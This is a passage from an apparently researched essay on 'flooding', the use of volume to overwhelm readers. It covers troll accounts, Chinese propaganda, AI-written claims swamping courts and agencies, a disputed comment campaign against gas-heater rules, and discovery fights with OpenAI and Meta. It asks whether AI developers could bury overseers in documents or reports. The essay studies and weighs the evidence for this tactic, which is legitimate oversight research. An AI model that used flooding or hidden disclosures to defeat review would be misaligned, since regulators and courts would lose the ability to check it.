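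The researchers had people label 450 tweets from each group, with three people reading each tweet. Among the supposed liberals, the share of tweets about politics or social justice fell from 54 percent in June to September to 35 percent in October and November. Tweets about entertainment, particularly music, made up much of the difference. Among the supposed conservatives, that share barely changed, going from 75 to 77 percent. Tweets that openly discouraged people from voting were rare.

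Cirone and Hobbs suggest that the agency may have been trying to distract liberals from the election. The difference between the two groups makes this more plausible, since an agency that simply wanted more followers would have had reason to post entertainment in both. But this is still a guess, and they acknowledge that their data cannot show which motive the agency had or how the posts affected readers.

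Even the amount of dilution is unclear. Both groups posted more often in the months before the election, so the share of political tweets could fall without their number falling. A follower of the supposed liberals might have received as many tweets about politics as before, along with more about music. Most followers presumably also read many accounts unconnected to Russia. If trolls wrote 2 percent of the posts in someone's feed, replacing all their political tweets with songs would change at most 2 percent of that feed.

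### Whether repeated propaganda spreads

Roberts tested a different claim about flooding, that people repeat a message more when they see it in more places, using 82,972 articles that 17 Chinese provincial newspapers published in 2012. Roberts first sorted the articles that cited Xinhua, the state news agency, into 28 themes. Roberts then took about 1,450 articles that represented these themes well and counted how many of the newspapers had printed nearly the same text. Articles on official ideology and corruption appeared in about ten newspapers on average, while entertainment articles appeared in fewer than one other newspaper.

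Roberts then took ten random strings of 15 characters from each article and searched for them on Google. The more newspapers had printed an article, the more often its wording appeared elsewhere online. Articles printed in eleven newspapers had about 83 more results on Sina, a popular Chinese blogging site, than those printed in ten, and about 21 more on Blogspot, an American site that China blocks. The pattern held when Roberts compared articles on the same theme.

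The 50c writers may have posted some of the copies on Sina, but they would have had little reason to post on Blogspot, where few people in China would see them. Roberts infers that ordinary people were copying the propaganda even when they could tell where it came from. Another explanation is that more newspapers and more bloggers cover important stories, even within a theme. Some copies might also come from websites that republish news automatically.

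The counts are rough. Roberts reports 45 additional results across all websites but 83 on Sina alone, even though the total should include Sina's results.

This evidence fits Roberts's early definition of flooding as making favoured information easy to get. It does not show that unwelcome news lost readers, because the searches measured only how far the propaganda spread. Roberts argues that flooding would draw readers away from such news, since people distracted by easily available stories have less time for others, and cites an interview in which a 50c writer described instructions to distract people from undesirable news.

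### Casual readers and investigators

The effect of small obstacles, or friction, on what people read is better documented than the effect of flooding. Google research cited by Roberts found that slowing search results by 400 milliseconds reduces the number of searches by 0.44 percent. After the Chinese government began slowing Google's services in 2010, the company's share of the search market there fell from almost a quarter to 3 percent in 2013, although the government also blocked its Hong Kong site and a large phone company dropped its search engine. Roberts also found that online discussion of self-immolations in Tibet lasted longer when they happened at weekends, when censorship was lighter. The day of the week probably has little to do with how interesting a protest is, so this is a reasonable test of censorship's effect. A similar test of flooding would compare protests that happened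 to attract a burst of government posts with similar protests that did not.

Roberts's review of the research, *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), finds that people are better able to resist censorship when they know about it, have a reason to seek the information, and have the resources to get around it. Investigators have a professional reason to look, usually start with a question and often know who holds the answer, but they can run short of time and money.

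Ordinary people can become more like investigators when something matters to them. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) describes how people who suddenly lose information they are used to getting have a reason to learn how to evade censorship. When China blocked Instagram, many users got around the Great Firewall for the first time (Roberts, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, The Monkey Cage, 2018). Roberts described new users who came for pictures of pop stars and soon moved on to banned political websites, in a talk covered by Stanford's APARC (*China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*). Flooding doesn't remove information, so it may not provoke the same reaction.

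The Chinese government can tolerate a determined minority getting past its censorship. China Books Review's *Behind the Great Firewall*, drawing on Roberts's research, describes this minority as more educated and wealthy than average and strongly interested in politics. A few such readers are unlikely to produce a large protest. But a single investigator who finds a company's damaging memo can publish it or take it to court. Suppose each investigator has a 5 percent chance of finding the memo, as in the earlier example of a million documents. If ten investigators search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Flooding that would satisfy a censor could therefore fail to protect a company. But if only one regulator has the power to demand the files, there is still a 95 percent chance that the memo won't be found.

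It is less clear whether investigators are as easy to divert as LiveJournal users. A written list of questions helps them return to the subject, and some can compel witnesses to answer. Sobolev's finding on the economy is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people are harder to distract from problems they can check for themselves. However, digressions are more harmful to investigators than to bloggers because they use up working time.

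A company under investigation controls a much larger share of what investigators receive than a troll does of anyone's Twitter feed, especially if only the company has the records they need. The small dilution that the Russian bots achieved on Twitter is therefore a poor guide to what a company could do with its own files.

A flood can also take more of a reader's time when their job requires them to read it. Someone scrolling through social media can pass 500 irrelevant posts in about eight minutes, at one second each. An official who must read 500 submissions properly, at ten minutes each, needs 83 hours, or more than two working weeks. Unlike the social media user, who can stop at any point, the official may have to answer every submission.

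## What has AI-written text done to public bodies that must read what they receive?

Courts, benefit offices and regulators are more like the overseers of AI systems than social media users are, because the law often requires them to read and answer what people send. Officials in many countries say AI is adding to this work. Most seem to be coping so far, and it is hard to tell how much of the increase AI has caused.

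### Surges that officials blame on AI

Schmitz and colleagues looked for surges in 12 countries, including Brazil, Germany, Japan and the United States. In each country they covered the same 13 areas of government, such as tax, health and the courts. An LLM with web search suggested 2,288 services that AI might be affecting. Further LLM calls gathered evidence on nearly all of them and criticised the results, and one of the researchers reviewed every recommendation to keep or drop a service. To stay in the dataset, a service had to meet three criteria:

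1. AI could plausibly make the service easier to use in some specific way. For example, a chatbot can draft a complaint that the person then submits online.
2. An official statement, an official action or another good source shows that demand has changed in a way that fits this explanation. A rising number of submissions is not enough by itself.
3. A government body or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper or a peer-reviewed study, attributes the change to AI.

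Only 84 services, in 11 jurisdictions, met all three criteria. The third was the hardest to meet. Officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

The 84 cases are 3.7 percent of the services screened, but this is not an estimate of how common flooding is. The researchers asked the LLM for services likely to be affected, which raises the percentage. The third criterion lowers it, because a surge counts only if someone has publicly blamed it on AI.

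Schmitz and colleagues also say that their data cannot show that AI caused any of the surges. Demand for public services changes for many other reasons, including new policies and the state of the economy. The researchers have figures over time for only 25 of the 84 services, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

They make a fair point that it would be odd for so many sources in different countries to have made the same mistake independently, but the sources may not be very independent. Officials everywhere read the same news about AI, and an agency with a backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own lack of staff. A caseworker who recognises a chatbot's phrasing also cannot tell whether the sender would have written without one. The officials' statements are therefore better evidence that people use AI to write to the government than that AI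 makes them write more often.

The researchers found qualitative flooding (longer or more complex submissions) in 76 cases, or 90 percent, and quantitative flooding (more submissions) in 50, or 60 percent. Both occurred in 42 cases, so only eight services received more submissions without also receiving longer or more complex ones. The difference may be partly because officials can often see signs of AI in a long letter, whereas a short online form looks much the same whether a person or AI filled it in.

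In 87 percent of the cases, the surge came from LLMs writing legally sophisticated text cheaply. People did almost everything else themselves, such as finding the right website and uploading the document. Schmitz and colleagues call this "agentic flooding", but they found no evidence of agents navigating government websites on their own.

When flooding increases both the number of items and the time a reviewer needs to examine each one properly, the effects multiply, because total reading time is the product of the two. If a court receives 55 percent more cases and each takes 50 percent longer to read, total reading time grows by a factor of 1.55 × 1.5, or about 2.3. Counting only the cases would miss more than half of the increase.

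Some German social courts, which hear disputes about welfare benefits and public insurance, had 55 percent more work in 2025 than in 2024, and attributed most of the rise to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. People who are refused a benefit now sue more often because suing is easy, although Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI improves their chances of winning.

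Something similar may be happening in US federal courts. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study by Shah and Levy that found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share of cases brought by people without lawyers and in the average length of those cases. This evidence is stronger than an official's impression because researchers can read the public court filings, but here too the role of AI is an inference.

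Most of the people behind these surges act in good faith, but some don't. In Brazil, for example, applicants tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. In a few cases, groups ran organised adversarial campaigns, submitting freedom-of-information requests or challenges to voter registrations in bulk.

The strain on public services has been moderate. Staff are overworked, and some agencies have asked for more money or for changes to the laws that require them to respond. Schmitz and colleagues consider these effects modest compared with those of earlier mass-comment campaigns. They expect that governments can stop most flooding, for example by charging fees, though this would somewhat burden people with legitimate requests.

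The more serious cases include the German social courts, civil claims in Britain and South Korea, and objections to property valuations in the Netherlands. In all of them, a submission can win the sender money or legally oblige the government to act. These services also had few formal limits on how much anyone could send, and had never needed them because preparing a submission was difficult enough to put most people off.

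### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In most of these cases, nobody was trying to overwhelm the reader. A dispute in Southern California is closer to an attempt to defeat a regulator with volume, although it is uncertain whether AI was involved.

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its staff proposed two rules to move the region from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set manufacturers sales targets for zero-emission models, rising from 30 percent in 2027 to 90 percent in 2036, and charged them a fee on gas appliances sold beyond the targets. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. On 6 June 2025, according to South Coast AQMD's *Rule 1111 and Rule 1121*, the board voted 7 to 5 against the rules.

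*Southern California Regulators Reject Plan to Phase Out Gas-Powered Furnaces* (McLaughlin, 2025) reports that staff received about 30,000 letters from the public before the vote. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten. In early 2026, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The newspaper relied on public records, which agency staff corroborated. Its article is available from Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. That headline overstates the article, in which the reporter wrote that it was not clear how the campaign had used AI.

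The consultant Matt Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had already publicly taken credit for the result in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections. Clevinger said that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, 20,000 messages would mean a response rate of about 4 percent, which real people could plausibly produce. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not tell the *Times* who had paid for the campaign.

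Klink also described how the agency amended the rules halfway through and pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. Rewriting a proposal would normally force its opponents to start again. This campaign did so, and its second round produced three times as many emails as the first. If the total for both rounds was 20,000, about 5,000 of the emails concerned the old version.

### What the agency could verify

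The agency's staff were suspicious of the emails. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several emails under different names came from the same CiviClick address. The shared address is weak evidence of fraud, because a company that sends emails for its users might well send them all from one address.

The agency's cybersecurity team then contacted 172 supposed senders, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (March 2026). Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it. A spokesperson told Takemura that five replies were too few to reach a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

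The agency was right to be cautious. If those five people were a random sample of the senders, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of emails sent without the person's knowledge would run from about 15 to 95 percent, or 3,000 to 19,000 emails. But the five were probably not representative, because someone who is angry to find their name on a letter has more reason to reply than someone who sent it and forgot about it. A person who clicked a button on a campaign website might also not remember the letter it produced. At the same response rate, the agency would have had to contact about 3,400 people to hear from 100.

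The agency also examined the emails' language and metadata. It found them suspect but did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Clevinger has since told the *Los Angeles Times* and Takemura that CiviClick did not use AI in this campaign, although the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly sceptical of this denial. Neither man has published evidence that would settle the matter, such as CiviClick's records of how it composed the emails.

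Campaigns elsewhere have raised similar doubts. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails, also sent through CiviClick, that supported a gas pipeline, and learned that the people named had not sent them. Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features, sent emails to members of the San Francisco Bay Area's regional air board. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that the *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed at least ten of those emails were sent without the consent of the people named. These numbers are small, but they cover only the few cases that someone checked.

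### Whether the emails changed the vote

People inside the Southern California agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said CiviClick's work made "the ultimate difference", but he and Clevinger were advertising their services. Clevinger also said they had won by one vote, but the rules needed two more supporters to pass, because a single switch would have produced a 6–6 tie.

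The board had plenty of other reasons to vote no. The day before the meeting, the federal prosecutor for the region, Bill Essayli, threatened to sue if it passed the rules. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas connections in new buildings. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and most of the board members who voted no were mayors, council members or county supervisors from the region.

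In public, these members talked about costs and the electricity grid. Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025) gives the burden on homeowners and small businesses as his reason. At the meeting he also worried about power cuts in extreme heat. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), written by a supporter of the rules who watched the hearing, blamed misleading claims by the gas industry and a lack of political courage, and did not mention the emails. On the winning side, Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025) credited the more than 250 people who had spoken out.

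The members' stated reasons do not rule out that the emails had an effect, since a politician worried about 20,000 angry emails would probably still talk about costs. Carlos Rodriguez, who voted no, said the proposal had made some people he represents "ready to run him out of town". He may have got that impression from the emails, or from talking to people in Yorba Linda, where he was mayor pro tem. The emails probably made it easier for some members to vote no, but there is no good evidence that they changed the two votes needed to change the outcome.

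### Volume and false identity

If the emails did influence the board, they did so mainly as a count of opponents, which could impress members who had not read them. A company that buries a memo among a million documents uses volume differently, to keep an investigator from finding the memo. No account of the case suggests that the agency overlooked an important comment because of the emails.

The main harm therefore depends on whether the people named as senders knew about the emails. If 20,000 residents knowingly sent them, the board learned something true about public opinion, even if a company with an interest in the result had paid to gather the emails. If most of those residents had never heard of the emails, the campaign deceived the board and misused people's names. The staff would have had the same amount to read in both cases.

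But the volume also made any false identities much harder to detect. If the agency had received five comments, as it usually does, someone could have telephoned every sender in a morning. It received more than 20,000 and contacted fewer than 1 percent of the senders. An inspector who receives 20,000 test results from an AI company would have the same difficulty checking that each one was genuine.

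Plummer told Planning Magazine that false comments also make real ones less credible, and that stricter checks will discourage some people from commenting. A campaign could benefit from this even after it was exposed. An agency that has come to distrust emailed comments may discount the next 20,000, including those that residents wrote themselves.

### Cheap writing and expensive reading

Whether or not CiviClick used AI, the campaign aimed to send personalised messages, which AI now makes easy to produce. Clevinger said that most platforms send standardised form letters, whereas his company sent personalised ones. Staff can read one copy of a form letter and count the rest. If each letter is different, someone has to read them all to find out whether any of them makes a new point. At two minutes each, 20,000 letters would take one person about 667 hours, or almost 17 working weeks.

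People running a campaign used to have to choose between form letters, which took almost no effort to produce but were also quick to read, and individual letters, which someone had to write one by one. Software could already vary the wording by swapping phrases in a template, as someone did with fake comments on US net neutrality rules in 2017. An LLM can write each letter from scratch, with its own structure and tone and with details that suit the supposed sender's job or town.

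AI has not helped officials read these letters as much as it has helped people write them. At one minute a page, a 4,000-page letter to a German social court would take 67 hours to read, or more than eight working days. The person who sent it may never have read it. A court could ask an LLM for a summary, and governments introduced AI tools of some kind in a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. But a judge who relies on a summary has to know that it left out nothing important. The law also often prevents agencies from leaving the decision to a machine.

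Faster writing affects who writes as well as how much they write. In the simple economic model that Schmitz and colleagues use, people submit a claim when they expect to gain more than it costs them. Suppose someone has a 20 percent chance of winning €300 in court, so the claim is worth €60 on average. If preparing it takes five hours and they value their time at €15 an hour, the claim costs them €75 and they give up. If a chatbot reduces the work to one hour, the cost falls to €15 and they sue. The court then has to handle a case it would not otherwise have received, and reading it takes as long as reading any other.

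The difficulty of writing to a court or an agency used to deter people who lacked legal knowledge or confidence, and many of them had valid claims. Some governments knew this and tolerated it, and some set benefit budgets on the assumption that not everyone entitled to the money will apply. A surge of valid claims from these people strains the service, but it also means the service is reaching more of those it is supposed to help.

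Companies have reasons to increase the volume further. Claims-management firms already submit compensation claims in bulk and keep part of the payout, so they profit from claims that would not be worth an individual's time. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets someone register an objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that recent plans for energy projects and environmental rules in the United States had drawn large numbers of comments, often written with automation tools and AI.

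Officials also used to be able to judge how much people cared by the effort a submission took. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public consultation depends on some friction for this reason, and asked how a mayor is to know what really matters to the public if AI reduces the effort to zero. Cabaldon has proposed a law that would allow agencies to ignore AI-generated comments, but agencies would first have to identify them.

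Before LLMs, a clerk could also often guess from a confused, badly written letter that the claim was weak. This was unfair to people who had a good case and wrote poorly, but it saved time. An LLM can give a hopeless claim the same structure and legal vocabulary as a strong one, so the clerk now has to check the facts and citations before dismissing either.

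## Could an AI developer overload the people investigating it?

An AI developer could overload its overseers with documents it hands over in lawsuits, reports it owes regulators, and material it publishes. Lawsuits have left the best record of attempts, because a party that receives too much can complain to a judge.

### Document dumps

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A document dump is a delivery so large or so badly organised that the recipient struggles to find what matters. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34 lets the side handing over documents either produce them as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organise and label them to match the other side's requests.

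Courts have used the rule to forbid the crudest document dumps. In *Money Mailer, LLC v. Brewer* (2020), a judge in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington wrote that a party may not "dump voluminous, poorly organized documents on its adversary". In *Goshawk Dedicated Ltd. et al v. American Viatical Services, LLC* (2009), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia quoted an earlier ruling against hiding relevant documents among large numbers of irrelevant ones. But the judge accepted that a party that produces documents as it ordinarily keeps them has no duty to label them.

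How much help the recipient gets depends partly on the judge. In *Kwasniewski et al v. sanofi-aventis U.S., LLC et al*, a case against a drug maker, the court expected records to be organized well enough that the other side could find what it had asked for "with reasonable effort". In *Recent Decisions Limit “Usual Course” Production Under Rule 34*, Wharton, Johnson and Betta (2009) saw a trend in two rulings that refused to let companies use the usual-course option. But eDiscovery Today's *No Further Organizing Needed for Production, Court Rules* (2024) reports that a judge later let defendants use that option to hand over emails without saying which request each one answered.

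Neither option limits the number of documents. If a million documents are relevant and the company keeps them in good order, it can send all of them. Even a small delivery can cause a dispute. The law firm Sidley summarised a case about hair relaxers in which the two sides fought over how 1,005 documents, totalling 13,682 pages, were organised. Reading them at a minute a page would take 228 hours, or nearly six working weeks.

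Tobacco companies provide unusually good evidence of intent. In 1988 J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, wrote in an internal memo that the company's aggressive approach to discovery had made lawsuits extremely burdensome and expensive for smokers' lawyers. Paraphrasing General Patton, he said the company had won by making the other side spend all of its money. A federal court quoted the memo in *Haines v. Liggett Group* in 1993. The approach worked for decades against individual smokers but failed against the state of Minnesota, which sued in 1994 and had the money to keep reviewing documents. The companies delivered tens of millions of pages, the judge ordered them to hand over their own indexes to the documents as well, and they settled in 1998 for more than $6 billion.

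### *The New York Times* v. OpenAI

AI developers keep so many records that the option of producing them as they are kept in the usual course of business is awkward. For example, the company's ordinary archive of ChatGPT conversations consists of billions of compressed files that outsiders cannot search without help from OpenAI's engineers.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles. Other news organisations brought similar suits, and the court combined them. The plaintiffs wanted to know how many of their articles OpenAI had used to train its models, and how often ChatGPT repeated those articles to users. Answering these questions meant searching collections too large for anyone to read in full.

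In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. It offered the plaintiffs a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco with laptops on which they could search the data themselves. In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. According to the motion, OpenAI's engineers later erased all the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one machine, and the plaintiffs then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run on their behalf.

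The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI had already searched for their articles, partly in an internal project called Giraffe. If so, OpenAI could have given them a short answer but instead offered a large amount of raw data, which would be the closest thing to flooding in the case. But OpenAI told the court in February 2025 that the Giraffe tool the plaintiffs had identified did not do what they were asking for.

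In the dispute over ChatGPT conversations, the plaintiffs wanted more material than OpenAI wanted to send. They asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, arguing that "more than 99.99%" of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Slams Court Order That Takes Them Up on Their Offer* (2025). In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said it had offered to pick out the potentially relevant conversations, partly by searching for strings of words that matched the plaintiffs' articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the full sample anyway. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that a second judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order.

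If OpenAI's percentage is right, the sample contains at most 2,000 relevant conversations. Someone who read 500 conversations a day, chosen at random, for 100 days could expect to see at most five of them. The plaintiffs still preferred the whole sample to a selection made by OpenAI, presumably because they did not trust OpenAI to choose. They could also filter out most of the irrelevant conversations by searching for text from their own articles. But a regulator looking for signs that a model had deceived its users would not know which words to search for.

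OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, two months before fact discovery was due to end, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was more than a thousand redactions per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, by which time the plaintiffs had lost more than five weeks. This was closer to concealment than to flooding, because the missing text hindered the plaintiffs more than the enormous size of the delivery did.

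Wang had already questioned OpenAI's motives. In an earlier order, she wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind about producing the sample or never intended to produce it, in which case it might have spent the time and money removing users' identities from all 20 million conversations "as a discovery tactic". She thought neither explanation reflected well on the company. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations.

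The July 2026 motion for sanctions mostly concerns missing evidence. A lawyer for the *Daily News* accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to an Associated Press story republished by the Free Speech Center as *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The judge had not yet ruled on the motion when OpenAI replied.

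### The late documents in *Kadrey v. Meta*

The clearest accusation of a document dump against an AI developer comes from a group of authors who sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. Meta produced 2,404 documents at 10 pm on 13 December 2024, the last day of fact discovery. *Bombshell allegations* (2024), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes the authors calling this a "massive, eleventh hour document dump". They said the file paths showed that Meta had collected hundreds of the documents in June and hundreds more in September. They wanted to question six witnesses again, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

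Meta replied that it had produced the documents when the authors asked for them. Their first requests, in April, had been narrow, and they had sent broader ones in the autumn. The judge accepted this and refused to reopen the depositions. He observed that the authors never claimed to have asked for these documents early on, and found that they had not shown improper delay (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 366*, 2025).

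The delivery was too small to hide much. One person reading 500 documents a day could finish it in a week, and the authors were citing the contents in court filings seven days later. But because it arrived late, they couldn't use the documents when questioning witnesses. A late delivery can therefore have the same effect as a large one, and a judge may find the sender's explanation reasonable.

Two months later, Meta found that a contractor had left 18,000 documents out of its review. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta updates Judge Chhabria on missed 18,000 documents* (2025) reports that only 356 of the 827 documents in the first batch Meta then handed over matched the authors' requests. The other 471 were included because they were linked to those. More than half of the batch was therefore padding of a kind, but it resulted from keeping related files together, and separating them might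 have made the relevant ones harder to understand.

The plaintiffs' *Kadrey motion for additional discovery* (2025) says that Meta's late documents had repeatedly forced the court to reopen parts of discovery. But Bloomberg Law's *Judge Wary of Authors’ Bid for More Meta Records in AI Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Judge Vince Chhabria telling the plaintiffs' lawyers that any gaps in the record were primarily due to "your side".

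There is no well-documented case of an AI developer deliberately flooding an inquiry. Nobody has published an AI company's equivalent of the R.J. Reynolds memo, and without one, the amount of material a company hands over is poor evidence of intent, because the investigators may have asked for that much. OpenAI would have given the news organisations six times as many conversations if it had met their first request.

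### What developers must report to regulators

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies whose models take the most computing power to train. It has additional rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

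SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On the incident form, they must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. That phrase is the closest SB 53 comes to a limit on length, and the law sets no maximum for a company's framework or release report.

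The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The code also calls for public summaries of the frameworks and model reports where these would help to assess or reduce risks. It sets no maximum length for the full documents.

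Both systems thus require summaries, which the developer writes. To check whether a summary left out something important, an overseer still has to read the underlying material or question the people who produced it.

### When punishing silence produces too many reports

Incident reporting could also produce a flood that no developer planned. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) showed how this can happen with reports of money laundering. US banks must tell the government about transactions they find suspicious. The government fines banks for failing to report transactions that turn out to be money laundering, but not for reporting innocent ones.

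In the model, a bank can spend *m* to examine a transaction, which gives it a high or a low signal of money laundering. It then decides whether to file a report, at a cost of *c*. The government sees only whether the bank filed, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows. It investigates unreported transactions with probability *I*₀ and imposes a fine *F* if it uncovers laundering. Let *β*₀ be the probability that a transaction with a low signal is laundering after all. The bank will report even these unsuspicious transactions if the fine it expects for staying silent exceeds the cost of filing:

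*β*₀ × *I*₀ × *F* > *c*

Suppose 10 of 1,000 transactions are money laundering and the signal is right 90 percent of the time. The bank gets a high signal for 108 transactions, nine of which are laundering, and a low signal for 892, one of which is laundering, so *β*₀ is 1/892. If filing a report costs $50 and the government investigates 1 percent of unreported transactions, the bank starts reporting everything once the fine exceeds 50 × 892 / 0.01, or about $4.5 million.

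With a smaller fine, the bank reports only the 108 suspicious transactions, and one report in 12 is correct. With a larger fine, it reports all 1,000 transactions, and one report in 100 is correct. The government could have worked out that rate without any reports.

The government catches fewer launderers as a result. In the model, it investigates a transaction more thoroughly when the transaction is more likely to be laundering. In this example, it would investigate 74 percent of the 108 reported transactions and catch about seven of the ten launderers. If the bank reported everything, the government could no longer use the reports to tell which transactions were more suspicious. It would investigate 9 percent of all transactions and catch about one of the ten launderers.

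A fine can also be too small. If examining a transaction costs the bank $10, it will not bother unless the fine is at least $171,000. There is a usable range between $171,000 and $4.5 million only because filing is fairly expensive. Takáts proves that such a range exists if and only if

*m* ≤ *c* × (1 − *α*)(2*δ* − 1) / (1 − *δ*)

where *α* is the share of transactions that are laundering and *δ* is the accuracy of the signal. With the numbers above, *m* can be at most 7.92 times *c*. If software cut the cost of filing from $50 to $1, the limit on *m* would drop to $7.92, below the $10 that the bank spends on each examination. Then any fine large enough to make the bank look would also make it report everything. The US agency that receives the reports, which Takáts cites, put the real cost at half an hour to three hours of a compliance officer's time. A language model could presumably draft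 the same form in seconds.

Takáts recommends lower fines and, if necessary, a fee for each report. The fee raises *c*, which gives the bank a reason not to file reports it doesn't think are warranted.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts points out that US fines and reports had risen while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen, but prosecutions could fall for many other reasons. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Stricter enforcement can therefore increase useful reporting, at least up to a point. This doesn't contradict Takáts, whose model predicts that fines help until they become excessive.

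SB 53 has the same imbalance as the banking rules, since it penalises a developer for failing to report an incident but not for reporting too many. The model otherwise fits SB 53 poorly. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the companies that face it. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, whereas US law deliberately leaves "suspicious" vague for banks. A developer can also describe how serious an incident was, while the bank in the model can only file or not file.

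The biggest difference is that banks report on their customers, while developers report on themselves. A report could lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity, so a developer has much more to lose by filing one than the time needed to write it. By Takáts's reasoning, that should discourage excessive reporting. Under SB 53, regulators should probably worry more about receiving too few reports from developers than too many.

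Crying wolf is more plausible in Europe, where the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover. It would also become more likely if lawmakers required developers to report vaguer events, such as any sign that a model had tried to deceive someone. A company running millions of agents might find thousands of possible examples a day, and its lawyers would have little reason to hold any back.

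Members of the public could also flood California's Office of Emergency Services, since they can report incidents to it without incriminating themselves. Writing a report with a chatbot takes almost no effort. A surge of reports to the office would probably look more like the AI-written complaints that other public bodies already receive than like a developer's strategy.

### Published safety reports

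Developers' public reports on new models vary widely in length. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was about 120 pages long, nearly three times as long as its report on the previous model. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, published a month earlier, was six pages long, and critics complained that it contained too little information.

A specialist can read 120 pages in a day, so length alone is not much of an obstacle. Checking the claims in those pages is harder, because an outsider can rerun some public tests on the released model but cannot confirm what happened in the developer's internal tests without the transcripts, which developers mostly keep private. If a developer released all the transcripts, outsiders would have more material than they had time to check. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack, for example, had only six days at OpenAI.

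A developer could still hide a serious finding in a long report by giving it one sentence on page 90. But a conscientious developer who ran more tests would also write a longer report. Critics who want more disclosure would have to accept longer reports, and it would be unfair to treat the extra pages as evidence of bad faith.

### What a developer would gain and lose

The main argument against flooding is that real documents can contain damaging evidence. The authors suing Meta found what they called outright admissions about "a pirated dataset" among the 2,404 late documents. A company that sends more files gives its opponents more chances to find such evidence, unless the additional files are harmless. Courts have forbidden companies from adding harmless files that nobody asked for.

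Producing documents is also expensive, because lawyers check them for confidential legal advice and private information before sending them. OpenAI said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery in the news case. AI tools reduce this cost, as the 19 billion redactions show, so the expense will probably deter companies less in future.

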